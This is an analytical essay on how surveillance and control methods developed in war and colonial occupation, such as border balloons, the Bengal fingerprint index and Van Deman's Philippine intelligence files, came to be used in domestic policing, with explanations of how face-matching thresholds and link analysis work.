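# How surveillance built for war and occupation reaches domestic policing

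## The routes by which control methods come home, and how to prove one

Armies and colonial governments have built many tools for identifying, tracking and listening to the people under their control, and police in their home countries have later adopted some of them. Surveillance balloons are a recent example. In August 2012 the US Border Patrol was testing two helium balloons, on loan from the Defense Department, above ranchland near Roma, Texas. Their cameras, 2,500 feet up, could pick out the make, model and colour of cars a couple of miles away, Sherman (2012) reported for the Associated Press. The military had used balloons of this kind to keep watch around its bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Defense Department later transferred balloons to the Border Patrol's parent agency, U.S. Customs and Border Protection, because the military no longer needed them in those countries, according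 to the agency's press release *CBP to deploy two additional aerostats in Rio Grande Valley* (2014). By 2017 six were flying in the region. The Army had handed over several systems with spare parts and was lending more, according to Stoeckmann's *Aloft and Alert* (2017), an article for the Pentagon's supply agency.

Migration is the documented movement of a tool, method, dataset, person or legal rule used to control a foreign, occupied or wartime population into domestic policing. Domestic policing includes immigration authorities such as the Border Patrol as well as local and national forces. Documentation is the hardest part of the definition to meet, but the balloons meet it easily because the agencies on both sides put the transfer in writing.

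The camera balloons came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the idea of watching the border from a balloon is older than those wars. The Border Patrol had already flown balloons in Arizona, on and off, for years, according to KPBS (2012), a public broadcaster in San Diego. Much larger radar balloons had been used to look for suspicious aircraft near the southern border since the 1980s. The Air Force ran that programme for nearly 25 years before the border agency took it over in 2013.

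### The boomerang thesis

The boomerang thesis generalises from cases like this. It holds that methods of repression developed abroad tend to return home, where governments use them on their own people. It began as an argument about fascism. In *Discours sur le colonialisme*, the Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire (1950) argued that colonial rule brutalises the coloniser, and that each atrocity the French accepted in Vietnam or Madagascar let a little more poison into Europe. One day, he wrote, the bourgeoisie wakes to "un formidable choc en retour", a tremendous return shock, with the prisons filling and the Gestapo at work. In Césaire's account, Europeans tolerated Nazism before they suffered it because until then its victims had been non-European. The word "boomerang" comes from a translator, and an older English version has "reverse shock".

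Hannah Arendt, the German-born political theorist, wrote of a "boomerang effect" in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She called the European seizure of Africa "the most fertile soil" for the later Nazi elite, who had seen there how to turn peoples into races and make their own the master race. But she also thought the extermination camps broke with every earlier form of domination, including slavery, because they benefited nobody. She exempted the United States, writing in 1959 that imperialism was the "one great crime in which America was never involved". The political theorist Patricia Owens severely criticizes this exemption in *Racism in the Theory Canon*. She argues that Arendt needed the American republic as the model for politics after totalitarianism, and so would not look at the colonial origins of its racial conflict.

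In lectures in 1976, the French philosopher Michel Foucault gave the thesis a more technical form. He said that colonisation carried European models to other continents but also had a "considerable boomerang effect" on how power worked in the West, which brought colonial models back and practised something like colonisation on itself. Foucault's version is easier to document because techniques and institutions leave contracts, manuals and personnel files. Césaire's claim is largely about a moral climate, and it is hard to see what document would settle it.

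### Coyne and Hall's channels and conditions

In *Tyranny Comes Home*, the American economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall try to explain the mechanism, starting with what they call coercive foreign intervention. In such an intervention, a government tries to change outcomes in another society against the wishes of some of its people, and spends resources on suppressing resistance. The term also covers preparing to intervene. Officials abroad face few of the courts, voters and constitutional limits that restrain them at home, so they can try out new forms of control more easily.

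In the two economists' account, what officials learn this way comes back through four channels:

- Power centralises. A national government at war takes over decisions, and local authorities that might have checked it come to depend on it.
- People acquire skills of control abroad, such as monitoring, censorship and the management of curfews. They also get used to exercising them.
- Those people take posts at home, in government or in firms that sell to it, and bring along both the techniques and a sense of what is normal. The leading example is Ralph Van Deman, an Army officer who compiled intelligence files in the Philippines and later ran military intelligence in Washington.
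- Equipment follows. A technology that made control cheaper abroad makes it cheaper at home as well.

The Texas balloons fit the equipment channel almost perfectly, including the border agency's remark about the "economic benefits" of surplus military gear. Skills and posts are harder to separate, because a skill only comes home when somebody employs the person who has it. The economists cite a count of 108 senior US generals and admirals who retired between 2009 and 2011, 70% of whom went to defence contractors or consultancies. This is good evidence that senior officers often move from the military into industry, but it isn't evidence about the police unless someone shows what those firms then sold and to whom.

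Coyne and Hall think that only some methods return, depending partly on whether officials can use them at home without the public noticing. Their example is the Congo Free State, the territory that King Leopold II of Belgium ran through mutilation and murder. Such brutality could not easily be imported into Belgium, because the public would have noticed it at once, and neither they nor Belgian institutions would have tolerated it. A file, a wiretap or a camera on a balloon is harder to notice, so if this condition is right, we should expect surveillance to return more often than other colonial methods.

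Whether a method comes home also depends on what judges and voters will accept. Judges with a narrow view of state power can block it, and voters can punish its use, but only if it is visible to them.

Another condition is whether people think the feared group is inside the country. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government was looking for terrorists who might be living anywhere in the United States, which blurred the line between foreign and domestic control. The economists see the same logic in the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. The sociologist Julian Go puts more weight on this condition than they do. Harvard Kennedy School's *A discussion with Julian Go* (2025) outlines his argument that British and American police imported colonial tactics at moments of perceived racial threat because they saw minorities at home much as soldiers had seen colonial subjects.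 An essay on the history site Bunk gives the example of Berkeley, California, where August Vollmer became police chief because leading citizens were worried about Chinese gangsters.

The theory is loose in some respects. The economists Coyne and Hall allow that the effect may be strong or negligible, that it may take decades to appear, and that foreign intervention is only one of several causes of growing state power. Such long delays make it difficult to say what would count against the theory, because a method that has not come home may still do so. They say that their own case studies, which they picked for present-day relevance, illustrate the theory but do not test it.

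### Five routes and the evidence for each

The channels explain why a control method might come home. We can determine whether a particular method did by tracing who passed it along. There are five main possibilities.

| Route | How the method travels | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Someone who used the method abroad takes a post with the police at home, or advises them | The same named person in both places, and a record of that person introducing the method |
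| Vendors | A company that supplied an army or an occupation authority sells to police at home | The same product or code on both sides, in contracts, manuals or technical documents |
| Export markets | A company or state sells a tool with a history in war or occupation to other countries, whose police use it on their own residents | A sale of the same product, and evidence that the police actually used it |
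| Legal precedent | A power that a government created for war or occupation becomes a basis for ordinary policing | The same statute, order or ruling, which police or judges cite as their authority |
| Government transfer | A military or colonial authority gives or lends data or equipment to police | The same database or the same physical equipment, with a transfer record, agreement or contract |

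Export markets fit the boomerang image least well because the tool ends up in a third country, whose people may have had nothing to do with the original war.

Each route has its own kind of misleading evidence. For personnel, it is the number of police officers who are veterans. Many are, but this shows little unless one of them brought a specific method along. Vollmer is a stronger candidate because he fought in the Philippines as a soldier and was running Berkeley's police by 1909. American police in those years took up pin mapping, marking crimes on a map to find where they cluster and sending officers there. In an essay reprinted in Al Majalla's *The Racist Origins of U.S. Policing*, Go presents this as a borrowing from the military. Vollmer's career shows only that he worked in both places. Full proof would also require testimony from him, or someone who worked with him, connecting the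 maps in Berkeley with the Army's maps in the Philippines.

Brand names can mislead when the route runs through vendors. A company can sell an army and a police force different products under the same name, or the same code under different names. A purchase order shows who bought a product but often not which features they turned on. This is hardest to establish for exports, where the buyer may be a secretive interior ministry. Legal precedent is easier to prove because lawyers have to cite their authorities. Government transfers are probably the easiest, since officials keep inventories of what they give away.

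### Parallel development

An army and a police force may use very similar tools with no known route between them. The rival explanation is then parallel development, meaning that both took the tool from a common civilian source and neither learned from the other. For example, a firm that makes cameras for shops can sell the same camera to a battalion and a city police department in the same month.

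Britain's national system for searching police photographs resembles the face matching that soldiers did in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the system traces the Police National Database to the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002, and to an inquiry that recommended pooling the records of local forces. The database opened in 2011, and the Home Office added face search in 2013 with software from a company called Cognitec. That history includes no military step. To show one, a researcher would have to find a link in Cognitec's earlier contracts or in the career of an official who ordered the software.

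The fact that an army used a tool first is weaker evidence of migration than it seems. Armies often have more money and fewer legal restraints than police, so they would tend to get new tools first even if the police ignored them. Shared details are stronger evidence, because two systems are unlikely to share an odd file format, a peculiar category of suspect or a mistake in the manual by coincidence. Police use that came before military use counts heavily against migration, at least of the basic idea, as the Arizona balloons do in the Texas case.

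The two explanations can both be true, since a police force can get its first version of a tool from the civilian market and a better one from the army. Even if a route is proven, the police might have ended up with something similar without it.

### How face matching works

Many recent arguments about the migration of control methods concern face-matching software. The software first finds the face in an image and straightens it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and different templates for photographs of different people. To compare two faces, the software computes a similarity score from their templates. If the score is above a set level, called the match threshold, the system reports a match. A false match is a reported match between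 faces that belong to different people.

A similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Each supplier also uses its own scale, so a threshold of 0.55 in one product may be stricter than 0.8 in another.

A one-to-one search compares a face with a single stored record to check that the person is who they claim to be, as phones and passport gates do. A one-to-many search compares one face, the probe, with a whole database to find out who the person might be. Live face recognition is a variant in which cameras compare each passer-by with a watchlist of people the police have chosen to look for.

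One-to-many search becomes much more prone to error as the database grows. Let *f* be the chance that a single comparison of two different people produces a false match, and let *N* be the number of people in the database. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match for someone who is not in the database would be 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. British police search about 19 million custody photographs, the pictures they take of people in detention. If *f* were one in a million, which would be excellent for unlocking a phone, a search would produce 19 false matches on average. At one in a billion, about 2% of searches would still produce at least one. Real comparisons are not independent, since some faces look like a great many others, but the risk of a false match still rises with the size of the database.

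The notation in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation by the US standards institute, reflects this. The false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who are not enrolled that still return someone, depends on *N* and the threshold *T*. The rate of missed matches depends on *N*, *T* and *R*, the number of candidates that someone examines. For investigations, NIST sets *T* to zero, so the software returns its best candidates however weak they are, and a person has to sort through them. For identification, *T* is above zero.

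Lowering the threshold finds more true matches but also produces more false ones, so whoever sets it is choosing which errors to accept. British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the national system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. They raised the threshold, and the share of searches that gave a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At the roughly 25,000 searches a month that the Home Office reports, that would be a drop from about 14,000 searches with leads to 3,500. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month, as Wilding and Boffey revealed from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Judging the decision would require knowing how many of the lost suggestions were wrong and how many were right, which the two percentages do not show.

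The National Physical Laboratory tested the software and found a false positive identification rate of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. A search for someone who was not in the database therefore returned a stranger about once in 2,500 tries if the person was white and about once in 18 if the person was Black. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported statistically significant differences by sex, skin colour and age at a threshold of 0.8. The same software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database, so a very high success rate does not rule out serious bias. The Home Office has since bought a replacement, which it says can run without significant differences between groups.

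Police can also change a threshold to fit the circumstances. Suffolk Police set their live facial recognition threshold at 0.55 or above where possible, but PoliticsHome found that the force would consider lowering it after a terrorist attack.

The main safeguard is the rule that a match is intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at the pictures and find other grounds before anyone acts. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know the rule, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on a match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage. A year earlier, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, as Wilding and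 Boffey noted, though nobody knew how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

### What link analysis does

Once a face match yields a name, link analysis software shows what other records the authorities hold connected to that name. It joins records about people, phones, vehicles and addresses into a network that an analyst can search. Each person or object is a point, and each recorded connection, such as a call between two phones or a car parked outside a house, is a line between two points. An analyst can start from a phone number and find everything within two connections of it, or check whether any chain of connections links two suspects who deny knowing each other.

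Before any of this works, the software has to determine which records refer to the same person. The M. Garcia in an arrest report may or may not be the Maria Garcia on a lease. If the program wrongly merges them, one woman's record will include the other's friends, debts and police history, and the finished diagram won't show the error.

Networks also grow quickly. If everyone has 40 contacts and none of them overlap, there are 1,600 people two steps away from a suspect and 64,000 three steps away. Real contacts overlap a good deal, which lowers the totals, but a clinic or taxi firm that hundreds of strangers have called can raise them again. If the search starts from a false face match, it centres on the wrong person and draws in that person's family and neighbours.

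## Fingerprint files, from Bengal to Scotland Yard

Police ran one-to-many searches on paper long before they had computers. In July 1901 Scotland Yard, the headquarters of London's Metropolitan Police, began filing criminals by their fingerprints, using a system that the police of Bengal, in British India, had developed a few years earlier. Edward Henry, who had previously run the Bengal police, was in charge. In *Imprint of the Raj*, Sengoopta (2003) traces the technique from its origins in colonial India to Britain. The historian Arnold, in *A handy detection method at tips of imperial fingers*, found the book informative but regretted its lack of footnotes. Two of the main participants also published their own accounts.

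### Herschel's contracts, pensions and prisoners

In July 1858 William Herschel, a young British administrator at Jungipoor in Bengal, hired a man named Rajyadhar Konai to supply road material. Herschel inked Konai's palm and fingers and pressed the hand onto the back of the contract. He had no theory of identification yet and only wanted to frighten Konai out of denying his signature later, as he recalled in *The Origin of Finger-Printing* (1916).

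Herschel began to take fingerprinting more seriously in 1860, when he moved to Nuddea, a district in turmoil over indigo growing. Landlords and tenants were fighting in court over rent, and many of the documents were forgeries. In about 1862 he asked the Bengal government to require fingerprints on such papers. The government did nothing, partly because officials didn't want a new controversy just as the district was calming down.

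William Herschel got his chance to use fingerprints officially in 1877 at Hooghly, near Calcutta, where he controlled the criminal courts, the jail, the registry of deeds and the payment of pensions. He began by fingerprinting the pensioners. Rumours about greased cartridges had helped to set off the rebellion of 1857, and he worried that Hindus might see the ink as a threat to their caste, so he made a show of having Hindus prepare it and take the prints. He then took prints from everyone who registered a deed and everyone he sent to prison. Convicts sometimes hired substitutes to serve their sentences, and a print on the warrant let the jailer check that the right person had arrived.

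All of these were one-to-one comparisons, so Herschel couldn't use them to identify a stranger. He asked the inspector of jails to try the method elsewhere, got a discouraging answer, and left India in 1878. His successors dropped the method.

A period newspaper article on Jack the Ripper Tour's *The Wonders Of Fingerprinting* gives two reasons why this happened in Bengal: few people there could write their names, and their features were "not easily distinguished by Europeans". *Pre-History of DNA ‘Fingerprinting’ in India* (2019) puts more weight on the British presumption that Indians were deceitful. Herschel's memoir supports that explanation better, since he wrote of his "distrust of all evidence tendered in Court" and hardly at all about faces. But he didn't think the problem was peculiar to India. In his 1877 letter to the inspector, he argued that a fingerprint would have settled the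 Tichborne affair in ten minutes. In that English scandal, a man called Orton had claimed to be the missing heir to a baronetcy.

### From callipers to ink

The Bengal police first tried to solve the one-to-many problem with a method from Paris. Alphonse Bertillon, a police official there, had found that certain bones stay the same length throughout adult life. He sorted people as small, medium or large on five measurements, such as the length of the head and the left foot, which gives 3⁵ = 243 groups. Bengal adopted a version of this method in March 1892. Henry (1900) explained in *Classification and Uses of Finger Prints* that the Bengal version left out eye colour because the iris varied little "amongst Orientals".

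Measurement error complicated searches. Clerks allowed for two millimetres either way, so a man whose head was close to the line between medium and long might be in either group, and the same could be true of his foot and forearm. In 1898, clerks looked in 4,623 pigeonholes for 500 searches, or about nine per search.

Henry became head of the Bengal police in 1891. According to *Finger Prints and Finger Printing* (Polson, 1951), he visited the scientist Francis Galton in London in 1893. Galton had shown that the ridge patterns on a person's fingers last for life, relying partly on prints that Herschel had taken in Bengal and repeated decades later. Henry began adding prints to the measurement cards, then looked for a way to index the prints so he could stop measuring people.

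By 1897 Henry had a system for filing fingerprints. Two senior officials, a surveyor and a former head of the weather service, met in his office on 29 March to compare the two methods, and they reported two days later. They gave Henry's clerks prints from people already on file, and the clerks found each match among over 8,000 cards within five minutes. The officials also liked that anyone could take the prints, since all the skilled work happened in a central office. On 12 June the Governor-General ordered the police to use the system throughout British India. According to Basu's *Hundred Years of Forensic Science in India (1849–1947)* (2020), Bengal's fingerprint bureau, in the Writers' Building in Calcutta, was the first in the world.

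According to Henry's figures, the Bengal police recognised 334 repeat offenders in 1896, all by measurement, and 628 in 1899, 569 of them by fingerprints. The new method may not account for all of the increase. Recognitions had already more than doubled between 1894 and 1896, and police will recognise more people as their files grow, however the files are indexed.

### The Henry classification, step by step

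Most finger patterns are either loops, in which the ridges curve round and leave on the side they entered, or whorls, in which they form circles or spirals. Henry counted the rarer arches as loops and composite patterns as whorls, so that every finger was one or the other. The clerk then took the ten fingers in five pairs. A whorl scored 16 in the first pair, 8 in the second, then 4, 2 and 1, and a loop scored nothing. Here is the example in Henry's book:

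| Pair | First finger | Second finger | Value of a whorl | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right thumb: loop | Right index: whorl | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | Right middle: whorl | Right ring: loop | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | Right little: loop | Left thumb: loop | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Left index: whorl | Left middle: whorl | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Left ring: loop | Left little: whorl | 1 | 0 | 1 |
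| Total | | | | 10 | 19 |

The clerk added one to each total, giving 11 and 20, and wrote the second over the first, as 20/11. The card went into the twentieth pigeonhole of the eleventh row, in a cabinet of 32 rows and 32 columns.

The scores work because they are the place values of a binary number. The first total, 10, is 01010 in binary, which records a whorl only in the second and fourth pairs. Each total can therefore take 32 values, from 0 to 31, so the two totals give 32 × 32 = 1,024 classes. No two arrangements of loops and whorls share a class. Adding one just makes the numbering start at 1.

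Some classes hold many more people than others. If people were spread evenly, a clerk with 30,000 cards would have only about 29 to look through. About 65% of fingers count as loops, so if each finger varied independently, 0.65¹⁰ or 1.3% of people would have no whorls, and class 1/1 would hold about 400 cards. On the same assumption, fewer than one person in 30,000 would have ten whorls. But Henry found that sets made up wholly or almost wholly of whorls were among the most common, which means that one person's fingers tend to be alike.

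He divided the crowded classes by finer details. Clerks noted which way each loop opened and counted the ridges between two fixed points. With these subdivisions, no group in the file of 8,000 held more than 10 to 20 cards. Even in one of the biggest classes, a full search of 30,000 cards took five or six minutes, while a search by body measurements could take an hour or more. In 1899, clerks making 500 fingerprint searches had to look in 707 pigeonholes, about a sixth as many as under the old system.

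The index needs prints from all ten fingers. Each missing print doubles the number of classes to search, so police with a single print from a burglary have to search 512 (2⁹) of the 1,024 classes, even if they know which finger left it. Scotland Yard didn't have a workable index of single prints until about 1930. For the file's first decades, police used it mainly to find out whether someone in custody had a record under another name.

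### Who worked out the arithmetic

Henry acknowledged that he had taken many of his terms and definitions from Galton. Pearson wrote in *Life of Francis Galton* that Galton had published almost everything in Henry's book by 1895, often in better words, and that "the numerical notation is the chief novelty". Pearson was Galton's friend and protégé, so he was hardly neutral. But if he was right, Henry may not have invented the most original part of the Henry system.

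Sodhi and Kaur, in *Scientific Racism faced by Indian Fingerprint Scientists during Colonial Rule*, credit the formula to two of Henry's sub-inspectors, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Henry had recruited Haque in 1892 by asking the principal of Presidency College in Calcutta for a student who was good at statistics. Henry's book has index entries for Galton, Herschel and an engraver who made prints of his own thumb, but none for Haque or Bose. Henry wrote that the arithmetical rule "was not discovered until after" an earlier key to the cabinet was in use, but he didn't say who discovered it.

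Official credit came late. According to a 1925 government letter cited by Sanskriti Magazine, Haque developed the primary classification, the part that produces the 1,024 classes. The government gave Haque and Bose 5,000 rupees each and an honorary title. Sodhi and Kaur, quoted in The Quint, argue that Haque had to apply for his money and that Bose got his only because Haque's award had set a precedent. They want to rename the method the Henry-Haque-Bose system.

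Most of the modern case for crediting Haque and Bose comes from Sodhi and Kaur, but the 1925 letter is good evidence, since the colonial government had no obvious reason to take credit away from Henry. Haque probably worked out the primary classification. Bose's part in it is harder to establish, although he later devised an index for single prints. Henry's contribution was to commission the work, test it and get two governments to adopt it.

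### The law in India and in Britain

Officials in India had legal powers over whole communities that police in Britain lacked. Under the Criminal Tribes Act of 1871, a provincial government could, with the Governor-General's approval, declare a tribe, gang or class of people criminal, and no court could question the declaration. Magistrates then registered the group's members, including people with no convictions. Officials could restrict where they lived and require them to carry passes when they travelled. The Act applied first in northern India, and the government extended it to Bengal in 1876.

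The fingerprint file developed in this setting, but the 1871 Criminal Tribes Act was not its legal basis. The Act did not mention fingerprints, and Henry described the Bengal file as a record of people "convicted of certain offences". Magistrates gained the power to order prints from any registered member only in 1911, under a new Criminal Tribes Act.

Fingerprinting in India extended well beyond police work and convicts. By 1900 the government was taking prints from military and civil pensioners, opium growers who received advances, emigrants signing labour contracts, thousands of postal workers and pilgrims to Mecca.

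In Britain the powers covered individual offenders. The Prevention of Crimes Act, also passed in 1871, set up registers of convicted people, and section 8 of the Penal Servitude Act 1891 provided for rules on photographing and measuring prisoners, as Garson (1900) noted. Britain had no equivalent of a criminal tribe, and pensioners did not have to give a thumbprint to collect their money. Britain therefore brought home the convict file but not the registration of whole communities. This fits Coyne and Hall's view that governments bring home the methods their own public will accept. Confirming this would require evidence that British officials considered going further and held back.

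### Scotland Yard adopts the system

Scotland Yard already used fingerprints before Henry arrived. In 1894, a Home Office committee had recommended that the police take them but index the cards by body measurement, because nobody yet had a complete index for prints. In 1900, Pearson watched the police quickly identify criminals by their prints. But the head of the office, the anthropologist John Garson, still preferred measurement.

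In 1900 a second committee, under Lord Belper, heard evidence from Henry and recommended his fingerprint classification. Henry also spent time organising police in the Transvaal, in South Africa, before joining Scotland Yard as assistant commissioner in charge of criminal investigation. By July 1901 Scotland Yard had given up body measurement. Polson writes that the new bureau's first staff got some basic instruction and otherwise taught themselves, using fingerprint forms Henry had brought from India.

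Few cases of surveillance methods spreading through personnel are this well documented. The same man ran the system in Bengal and London, there are records of him introducing it in London, and his staff there learned from paperwork made in the colony.

The courts took longer to persuade. Police matched a bloody thumbprint on a murdered tea planter's calendar to his former servant, Kangali Charan, whose prints were on file from an earlier conviction. In 1898 a Bengal court convicted Charan of theft but not of murder, because nobody had seen the killing. At a London murder trial in 1905, the judge told jurors not to rely on a print alone. Sengoopta writes that by 1909 the Court of Criminal Appeal was willing to accept fingerprints as the only evidence of identity.

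### Could London have got it elsewhere?

The idea of identifying criminals by their fingerprints also came from Tokyo, where Henry Faulds, a Scottish doctor, proposed it in the journal *Nature* in October 1880. Herschel published a reply about his own work, according to the website thespace.ink. Faulds understood the uses of fingerprints in detective work earlier than Herschel did, but he didn't have decades of repeat prints to show that the patterns last, nor a usable classification until Edward Henry's was already in use. Sengoopta attributes both failures to Faulds's lack of colonial power. Herschel could experiment on prisoners and pensioners because he governed them. This argument is persuasive about the repeat prints but less so about the classification, which Sengoopta concedes someone could in theory have devised anywhere.

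An ordinary police force in Argentina had a working fingerprint index about five years before Bengal did. In 1891, Juan Vucetich's superior in the Buenos Aires provincial police showed him a French article based on a lecture by Galton. By 1 September, Vucetich had a ten-finger system and had recorded 23 people with it. The next year his bureau matched bloody prints on a door to Francesca Rojas, who had accused a neighbour of killing her two sons, and she confessed. Polson saw no sign that Henry had borrowed from Vucetich's system. But Vucetich was not wholly independent of Bengal, because Galton's research had drawn on Herschel's collection, including one of the contracts with Konai's handprint.

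Even without Henry, Scotland Yard would probably have had a fingerprint index within a few years. It was already taking prints, and Pearson thought that any inventive person in Garson's job could have found a way to subdivide the loops. Bengal supplied the index it adopted, a trained administrator and proof that the system worked on a large scale.

The boomerang metaphor also seems a poor fit because methods and findings moved in several directions. Body measurement went from Paris to Calcutta, Galton's findings went from London to Calcutta and La Plata, and Henry's index went from Bengal to London. Miller, in *Julian Go, Policing Empires*, suggests that "feedback" is a better word for this kind of exchange, in which each police force changes what it receives. The exchange continued after 1901. In 1904 W. L. Conlay, a police officer from the Federated Malay States, visited Scotland Yard to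 study the Henry system. He thought it had faults and devised his own, in which Henry saw no advantage. The Malayan police began with Henry's system, but six months later they tried Conlay's and came to prefer it.

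## Army intelligence, from the Philippines to the United States

Ralph Van Deman ran an office in the Philippines that kept files on prominent Filipinos. He came home in 1902, but the US Army didn't let him set up anything similar in Washington until May 1917. Scotland Yard had moved much faster with Edward Henry's fingerprint index, adopting it about a year after he described it to a committee in London.

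### The files in Manila

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and then went to war with Filipinos who wanted independence. To defeat them, the Army and the colonial government built police and intelligence units more modern than any on the American mainland, according to McCoy's *Policing America's Empire* (2009). These units included the Manila police, the Army's intelligence office and the Philippines Constabulary, a police force for the whole colony. They used the telegraph, kept files of photographs and indexed their records with codes of letters and numbers.

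Van Deman worked in Manila at the Bureau of Insurgent Records, which became the Philippine Military Information Division under him. Its files covered people's appearance, money, property, family, friends and politics. An officer who suspected one man could look up his relatives and associates, much as an analyst does now with link analysis software.

The Constabulary also used informers and infiltrators. Kramer (2011), in a review of *Policing America's Empire*, notes that one of its undercover operatives was Manuel Quezon, later the first president of the Philippine Commonwealth. According to McCoy, colonial officials used the information they collected to catch rebels and to control Filipino politicians by threatening them with scandal. In *Enforcing Empire Through a Global Surveillance State*, an excerpt from a 2017 book, McCoy adds that no court, constitution or civil society restrained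 these officials. Coyne and Hall give much the same reason why governments try out new methods abroad.

The Army's interest in intelligence was older than the colony. It set up a Military Information Division in 1885 to gather information about foreign armies (Tagg, 2017, *Ralph Van Deman becomes father of modern American military intelligence*). Van Deman joined the division in 1897, the year before the war with Spain (Hoover Institution, *Inventory of the Ralph H. Van Deman papers, 1833-1973*). He owed his enthusiasm for intelligence to Colonel Arthur Wagner, whom he met while studying at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing World War I and the Origins of U.S. Military Intelligence*. Van Deman had therefore already worked in intelligence before he went to Manila, where he gained practice in using it on civilians.

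### A long wait for demand

After returning to the United States, Van Deman wrote a history of the Army's intelligence work from 1895 to 1903 to show how much the Army needed it, but his superiors showed little interest in the history or in his abilities. By 1907 he was in charge of maps. The Army moved its intelligence office into the War College in 1908 and put it under an unsympathetic committee in 1910.

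*The Middle Years (1914-1939)*, a history prepared for the Senate's 1970s investigation of the intelligence agencies, says that Van Deman returned from another posting in Asia in 1915 to find wartime reports from military attachés around the world lying in dusty piles at the War College. Nobody had sent them on. He also found telegrams marked urgent from the American expedition then chasing Pancho Villa through Mexico. He asked for a proper intelligence division, but the Chief of Staff, Hugh Scott, ignored the request. When Van Deman then tried to move the work to Fort Leavenworth, Scott stopped that too.

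The United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. According to Peyton March, who later became Chief of Staff, the Army had two officers and two clerks working on intelligence. Van Deman asked Scott three more times for an intelligence unit. After the third attempt, Scott told him to give up and not to take the idea to the Secretary of War, Newton Baker.

Van Deman got around the order by going through other people. While escorting the novelist Gertrude Atherton on a tour of training camps, he persuaded her to raise the matter with Baker. The next day he told the same story to Washington's police chief, who often had breakfast with Baker. By the end of April Baker had sent for Van Deman, and they talked for an hour. Stewart explains in *War Department Stands Up Military Intelligence Section (3 MAY 1917)* that the War Department created a Military Intelligence Section on 3 May, and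 that it became a full division by the end of the war.

Van Deman is Coyne and Hall's leading example of a person who brings skills of control home. But for fifteen years he did almost nothing with those skills, although he held several suitable posts and badly wanted to use them. He also needed a government that wanted his training, and Baker agreed within a month of the declaration of war.

It is hard to say how much the Philippines contributed, because a country entering a world war with four people in military intelligence would have hired more anyway, and it had other places to learn from. Marlborough Churchill, who took over from Van Deman in 1918, had spent 17 months observing the war with the French army and seems to have had no experience of intelligence work. Domestic surveillance continued under him. Van Deman probably got the organisation started sooner than anyone else would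 have, and he may have made it more willing to spy on civilians.

### Volunteers and telegrams

The new section soon began doing police work. Its agents went undercover among the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, in the Northwest, and among citizens of enemy countries in New York, Philadelphia and Chicago. In July 1917 Van Deman began placing operatives in defence plants. By August his men were investigating and arresting so many civilians that the Attorney General complained, and Baker told them to report enemy agents to the Justice Department instead.

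Van Deman also relied on the American Protective League, an organisation of private citizens who looked for German sympathisers, radicals and opponents of the war. By McCoy's count, the partnership produced more than a million pages on German Americans and over three million investigations in slightly more than a year, or roughly 8,000 investigations a day. If the two totals cover the same work, there was only about one page for every three investigations, so most of them can't have been substantial. *The Middle Years* says that some of what Van Deman's volunteers sent in may have been reliable, but most was gossip and some was lies.

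McCoy traces the league to methods developed in the colony. The structures are similar, since Army intelligence in Manila had depended on the police and the Constabulary for much of its work, and at home it depended on the league's volunteers. But the league was private, unlike the Constabulary, and it began with encouragement from the Justice Department, which had not run the Philippines. Van Deman used the league eagerly and helped it grow, but that does not mean he designed it.

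In a mostly admiring review, Kramer finds the case for Van Deman as the carrier of intelligence techniques "compelling" but asks, "is technique destiny?" He thinks McCoy claims more than the evidence supports in attributing the league to colonial technologies, and wartime hostility to Germans to an "imperial lens" of race. The second claim has some support, since the intelligence division wrote of domestic problems arising from "our mixed population". Still, the war with Germany seems a sufficient reason for Americans to have suspected Germans.

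Six years after that review, McCoy again wrote that the lessons of the Philippines "migrated homeward" during the First World War and formed the country's first internal security apparatus. Other writers have made stronger claims on less evidence. Woodman (2020), in *Chickens Come Home to Roost*, claims that the authorities put down West Virginia's coal miners in 1920 with methods perfected in the Philippines, but names no method or officer. The historian Jeremy Kuzmarov, reviewing McCoy's book for History News Network (2009), welcomed it as a corrective to supporters of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. That judgement concerns American power abroad more than the methods brought home.

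Military intelligence also got access to telegrams through its code-breaking office, MI-8, which operated in New York disguised as a commercial business. Western Union, the country's largest telegram company, secretly agreed to let the office read messages sent over its cables, and Postal Telegraph and the All-American Cable Company made similar agreements. This is weak evidence that military surveillance migrated into domestic policing, because the office's task was espionage against foreign governments. Its head, Herbert Yardley, had come from the State Department and worked on codes with the American army in France.

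### The retreat, and what Van Deman kept

Officials began to restrain this apparatus before the war ended. In spring 1918 Van Deman was recruiting another network of agents in the Midwest and elsewhere, including railway agents, lawyers and private detectives who worked for mining companies. When Baker found out, he sent Van Deman overseas, and the Army dropped the new network but apparently kept others.

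The partnership with the league became public in 1919, and Baker called for an end to using private citizens as spies. After President Woodrow Wilson left office in 1921, Republicans abolished much of the wartime security system. In 1929 Secretary of State Henry Stimson closed MI-8 on the grounds that gentlemen do not read each other's mail.

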